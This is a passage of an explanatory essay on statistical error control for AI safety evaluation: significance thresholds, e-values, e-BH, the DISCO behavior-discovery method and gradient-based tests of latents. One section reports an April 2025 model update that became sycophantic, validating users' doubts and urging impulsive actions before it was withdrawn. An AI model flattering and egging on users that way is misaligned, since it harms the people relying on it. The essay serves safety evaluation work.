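Developers can still publish category rates beside the average, along with the number of prompts, confidence intervals that account for the number of categories, and the rate of the most severe failures. Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting most of these together instead of reducing them to a ranking. If a developer announces the full list of categories in advance and publishes results for all of them, readers can see the other results when someone singles out a bad one.

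Category rates also let readers apply their own priorities. An equally weighted average falls by the same amount whether refusals drop 5 points for requests about biological weapons or for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Few safety teams would consider those drops equally serious, but they can't tell from the average which one occurred.

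## Which mistake costs more, and how a second test changes the answer

A stricter significance threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Where to set it depends on how harmful each mistake is, which depends on how people use the result. Brain researchers usually publish the result, while a safety team may use it to decide whether to ship a model, hold it back or run another test, which often takes few resources.

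### False findings in brain research

*The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* describes the conventional view that reporting an effect that isn't real is a "bigger sin" than missing one that is. The article traces this view to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1925, but the passage it quotes is milder. Fisher wrote that researchers using the 5% level would "follow up a false indication" about once in 22 trials. He was treating a significant result as a reason to run another experiment, which is closer to screening than to publishing.

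Publication makes false positives more harmful. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, argue that later studies can correct a missed effect, but a false positive is hard to refute because journals rarely publish failures to replicate. They give an example from when Miller was a graduate student. His fMRI study and a rival study by Schacter and colleagues both looked for brain activity that distinguishes true memories from false ones, but found small areas in different parts of the brain. Miller's results were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and his team never released them. A major journal published the other team's uncorrected results. Nearly all later studies of the question also used uncorrected thresholds, and their findings have been hard to replicate.

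*Cluster failure revisited* estimates that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies formed their clusters with a threshold that can severely inflate false positives.

By contrast, *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research* (2009) argues that strict thresholds push researchers toward studying large effects, and toward sensation and movement instead of complex thought and emotion, and that they weaken meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. That argument undercuts the claim that misses are easy to correct, because someone has to look again, and a negative result gives them little reason to.

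### Missed hazards and swamped reviewers

A missed hazard can reach users within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

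OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on indirect or qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good, which means accepting more false alarms. A looser statistical threshold would not have been enough, because no deployment evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could undo the mistake with a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has more reason to fear a miss.

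False alarms also cause problems, as software companies have found with AI-generated bug reports. Google stopped accepting one kind of vulnerability report in October 2026 because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

False alarms can also cause misses. After a flood of low-quality AI bug reports, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open, according to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. The security startup Bynario then found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple's system blocked the report because Bynario had reached its limit. A safety team that flags thousands of latents could miss an important one in the same way.

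### Strict and loose screens

Bennett and colleagues simulated an image of 10,000 pixels in which 2,500 contained a real signal. Testing each pixel at p < 0.05 without correction detected 80% of the signal. Benjamini-Hochberg detected 54% and Bonferroni 16%. The first three rows of the table show these rates as counts, and the last two rows use the same detection rates for an image in which only 25 pixels contain a signal.

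| Pixels with a signal | Screen | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Strict (Bonferroni) | 400 | 2,100 | 0 |
| 2,500 | Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 1,350 | 1,150 | 70 |
| 2,500 | Loose (uncorrected) | 2,000 | 500 | 375 |
| 25 | Strict (Bonferroni) | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| 25 | Loose (uncorrected) | 20 | 5 | 499 |

When signals are common, the loose screen finds 1,600 more of them than the strict one and adds 375 false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss. When signals are rare, it finds 16 more and adds 499 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 31 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using it. That is plausible for a dangerous behavior in a widely used model, but not for a curiosity in a research paper.

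A team can also start from the number of false alarms it will accept. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares moderation models by setting each one's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, the Iris model catches 78.6% of harmful requests and a DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. The two models have nearly the same F1, a standard score that combines misses and false alarms at a single cutoff. The Iris model scores each request in 14 harm categories and uses the highest score to decide whether to flag it, so low scores in the other 13 don't offset a high one.

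Even if a limit keeps false alarms to 5% of safe requests, reviewers can have many to check. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the Iris model would catch about 79 and also flag 495 safe ones, so only about one in seven flagged requests would be harmful.

Costs also imply a cutoff for each unit. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, it pays to flag a unit whenever the probability that its effect is real exceeds

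1 / (1 + R).

For R = 20 this is just under 5%, so the team should flag many units that probably have not changed.

*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) estimates such probabilities without averaging units together. Results from related units set each unit's starting probability, which its own result then raises or lowers. A unit with few neighbors starts from the overall rate. This method penalizes an isolated effect less than a block mean does, but if none of a latent's many neighbors has changed, the latent still starts with a lower probability and needs stronger evidence of its own.

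### Searching first and testing later

Researchers who can collect new data can use a loose threshold to search for differences, then a strict one to test what they found on data they didn't use in the search.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, applies this to AI agents that look for patterns in another model's behavior. An agent might propose that the model writes longer recipes for a particular dish in French than in English. The study distinguishes such a pattern from a single striking example, which may not recur.

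The researchers first tried five methods that did no statistical testing. One asked the target model about its own behavior, while another used an investigator agent that kept a research log and used it to choose its next queries. To check each claim, they ran 100 new queries. Averaged over tasks, the methods' false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so roughly two in five claims were false even with the best method.

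They then gave each method half of the query budget for discovery and divided the other half equally among the proposed behaviors for testing. An agent proposes a behavior after seeing examples of it, so those examples cannot also be used to test it.

A safety team could use the same approach on hazard categories. In the earlier example with 20 categories, 200 prompts in each gave about a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10% in one category. The team could instead run 100 prompts in every category, pick the four with the largest increases, and run 500 new prompts in each of those, for the same total of 4,000 prompts per model. The affected category would be among those four about 97% of the time, and the second test would then almost always detect the rise, even with a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

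The gain comes from sending more prompts where they are needed. This is impossible when comparing latents, because every prompt already gives an activation for all of them. If only one latent among 32,768 rises, by six standard errors, testing all latents on all the prompts detects it 91% of the time. Shortlisting latents at p < 0.001 on half the prompts and testing the shortlist on the other half detects it about 79% of the time. Splitting the prompts still makes sense if researchers used the first half to come up with the hypothesis, or if they plan to intervene on each latent separately.

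### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Madras and colleagues measure evidence in the testing phase with e-values. An e-value is the amount of money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets must be fair or unfavorable, so the expected amount is at most $1.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts. The gambler stakes everything on each prompt. An unsafe answer multiplies the money by 5 and a safe one by 0.918. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is

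0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1,

so the bet is fair. Five unsafe answers in 50 prompts would turn $1 into about $68, while one unsafe answer would leave 8 cents. With fair bets, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

The gambler can carry the winnings into a new batch of prompts or stop at any time. An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this, because a researcher who keeps adding data and checking for significance gets many chances at a false positive.

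Researchers can convert a p-value into an e-value with

E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where they choose κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts K e-values from largest to smallest. For a target false discovery rate of α, the cutoff at rank k is

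K / (α × k).

The procedure finds the lowest-ranked e-value that reaches its cutoff and reports the hypothesis for that e-value and all those ranked above it. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) points out that this is the same as applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the reciprocals of the e-values.

The table converts the six invented p-values from the first correction example to e-values, using κ = 0.5 and a target of 10%. It also shows the e-values if two more batches of prompts gave the same p-values, which cubes each e-value.

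| Category | p-value | E-value, one batch | E-value, three batches | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.002 | 11.2 | 1,398 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 0.018 | 3.7 | 51.8 | 30 |
| Fraud | 0.023 | 3.3 | 35.8 | 20 |
| Privacy | 0.031 | 2.8 | 22.9 | 15 |
| Hate speech | 0.045 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 12 |
| Medical advice | 0.640 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 |

After one batch e-BH reports nothing, although Benjamini-Hochberg kept four of these categories at the stricter 5% level. After three batches, e-BH reports five.

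Although e-BH loses power, it controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. If the procedure reports n hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(αn), so 1/n is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false positive adds 1/n to the share of false positives, so that share cannot exceed α/K times the sum of the e-values for all true null hypotheses. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and expected values add up even when the e-values are correlated, so the expected share is at most α. This guarantee is useful for related latents or behaviors, where the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee may not apply.

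*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target. The procedure therefore misses real effects that it could have reported without exceeding the target.

### What the correction cost, and what DISCO adds

Madras and colleagues used a somewhat more powerful version of e-BH with a 10% target. The table shows the average number of behaviors per run on their text tasks. A behavior counts as confirmed if it reached p ≤ 0.05 on the 100 new queries.

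| Search method | Claimed, no e-BH | Confirmed, no e-BH | Claimed, with e-BH | Confirmed, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 7.50 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Uniform probing | 6.01 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 7.50 | 2.19 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 7.50 | 3.14 | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Investigator agent | 7.50 | 4.01 | 3.20 | 3.03 |

e-BH cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average across text and image tasks. Part of that loss comes from using half of the queries for testing, rather than from the correction itself.

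Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the search method. With the investigator agent, leaving out e-BH gained about one confirmed behavior per run and added 3.3 unconfirmed claims. When the search consisted of asking the model, it gained half a confirmed behavior and added 6.3 unconfirmed claims, or about 12 for each confirmed behavior gained. False alarms are therefore easier to tolerate when the search method is better.

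The guarantee also depends on clear hypotheses. On one image task, which tested whether a model mostly draws right-handed people, asking the model still gave a false discovery rate of 29% with e-BH. The researchers suspect that some of the proposed behaviors were too vague to test properly.

The DISCO method addresses another source of lost power. With e-BH, researchers have to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If they allow for 60 but test only 20, every cutoff is three times as high as necessary. DISCO avoids this by using the number actually tested.

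This is risky because the number can depend on the results. If an agent stopped proposing hypotheses after one lucky result, the cutoffs would be lowest just when a false positive looked strongest. DISCO therefore restricts what the agent can learn. In each round, it picks a hypothesis, runs new queries and multiplies that hypothesis's e-value by the result. In the standard version, the part of the system that picks hypotheses sees only which broad range each e-value falls in, never the model's answers. DISCO stops querying a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a fixed ceiling (50 in the experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three).

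With these restrictions, the false discovery rate is at most

α × A + K_max × P,

where A is the largest expected e-value of a null hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, P is the chance that a null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and K_max is an upper limit on the number of hypotheses. For a target of 5%, typical settings give bounds between 4.6% and 11%, and researchers can lower α to compensate.

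On the text tasks, DISCO found an average of 7.11 confirmed behaviors, compared with 4.39 for a similar method that fixed the maximum number in advance. On the image tasks, the averages were 6.92 and 4.11. Both methods found about one confirmed behavior on the task about when a model can draw accurate reflections.

The choice of target error rate made little difference. Tightening DISCO's target from 10% to 2.5% on the text tasks lowered the average number of behaviors found only from 7.11 to 6.56. A simpler rule, which reported any behavior with an e-value above 10, found 7.86 on average with almost no false discoveries. But that rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, and it failed to control the rate in a simulation where real behaviors were rare, for the same reason that the loose screen did badly with 25 signals.

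The tasks covered harmless topics, such as recipe length and the color of cats. The study also reports how many behaviors were found, but the total number is unknown. The study is therefore good evidence that testing on new data removes false claims, but much weaker evidence about how often such a search would miss a rare hazard.

### Changing a unit and watching the output

Testing on fresh prompts can confirm that a latent is more active when a model misbehaves, but not that the latent causes the misbehavior. Researchers can test for causation by changing the latent's activity directly, as in the steering experiments with the persona latent. Such interventions are routine in models, but brain researchers can rarely switch off a chosen group of cells in a healthy person.

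Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone generally cannot settle the question. In one of their examples, two activations always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first predicts the output perfectly, which implies that raising the first would raise the output, but raising it alone would not change it. More prompts would not help, because the two activations would still match. Correlations, rank tests and differences between group averages have the same limitation.

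The gradient supplies the missing information, because it measures the output's sensitivity directly. The predicted effect of an intervention is

average of (change in activations · gradient),

where the dot has the same meaning as in the trait-score formula. Gradients predicted the direction of a removal's effect 91% to 97% of the time, against only 17% to 35% for probes.

The figures for probes look worse than guessing partly because of how the researchers scored them. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, while many latents fire earlier. For those latents a probe predicts no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong sign. The probes also overestimated effect sizes for latents chosen by a statistical test, where a small push typically had only 3% to 5% of the effect the probe implied.

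The gradient method also becomes less accurate as changes get larger. Its predictions were accurate for small changes and still useful when the researchers changed a latent by as much as its highest observed activation. For most latents, at five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size.

A significant block mean is even less informative about interventions than a significant result for a single latent, because it doesn't identify which latent to change. Suppose four latents in a block each rise by one unit after fine-tuning. Raising the first by one unit increases the score for a harmful answer by 2, raising the second lowers it by 2, and raising either of the others has no effect. The block mean rises by 1, which a test could easily detect. But reversing the change in all four latents would leave the score unchanged, while reversing only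 the first would lower it by 2. The block mean would rise by 1 no matter which latents had these effects.

Gradients cover every latent at once, which makes it practical to examine the individual latents in such a block. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose sets of up to ten latents per task, then measured the effect of removing each set on prompts they had not used to choose it. In every combination of model and task, these sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. A significant block may be reason enough to delay a release, but the team needs to know which latents to change before it can repair the model.
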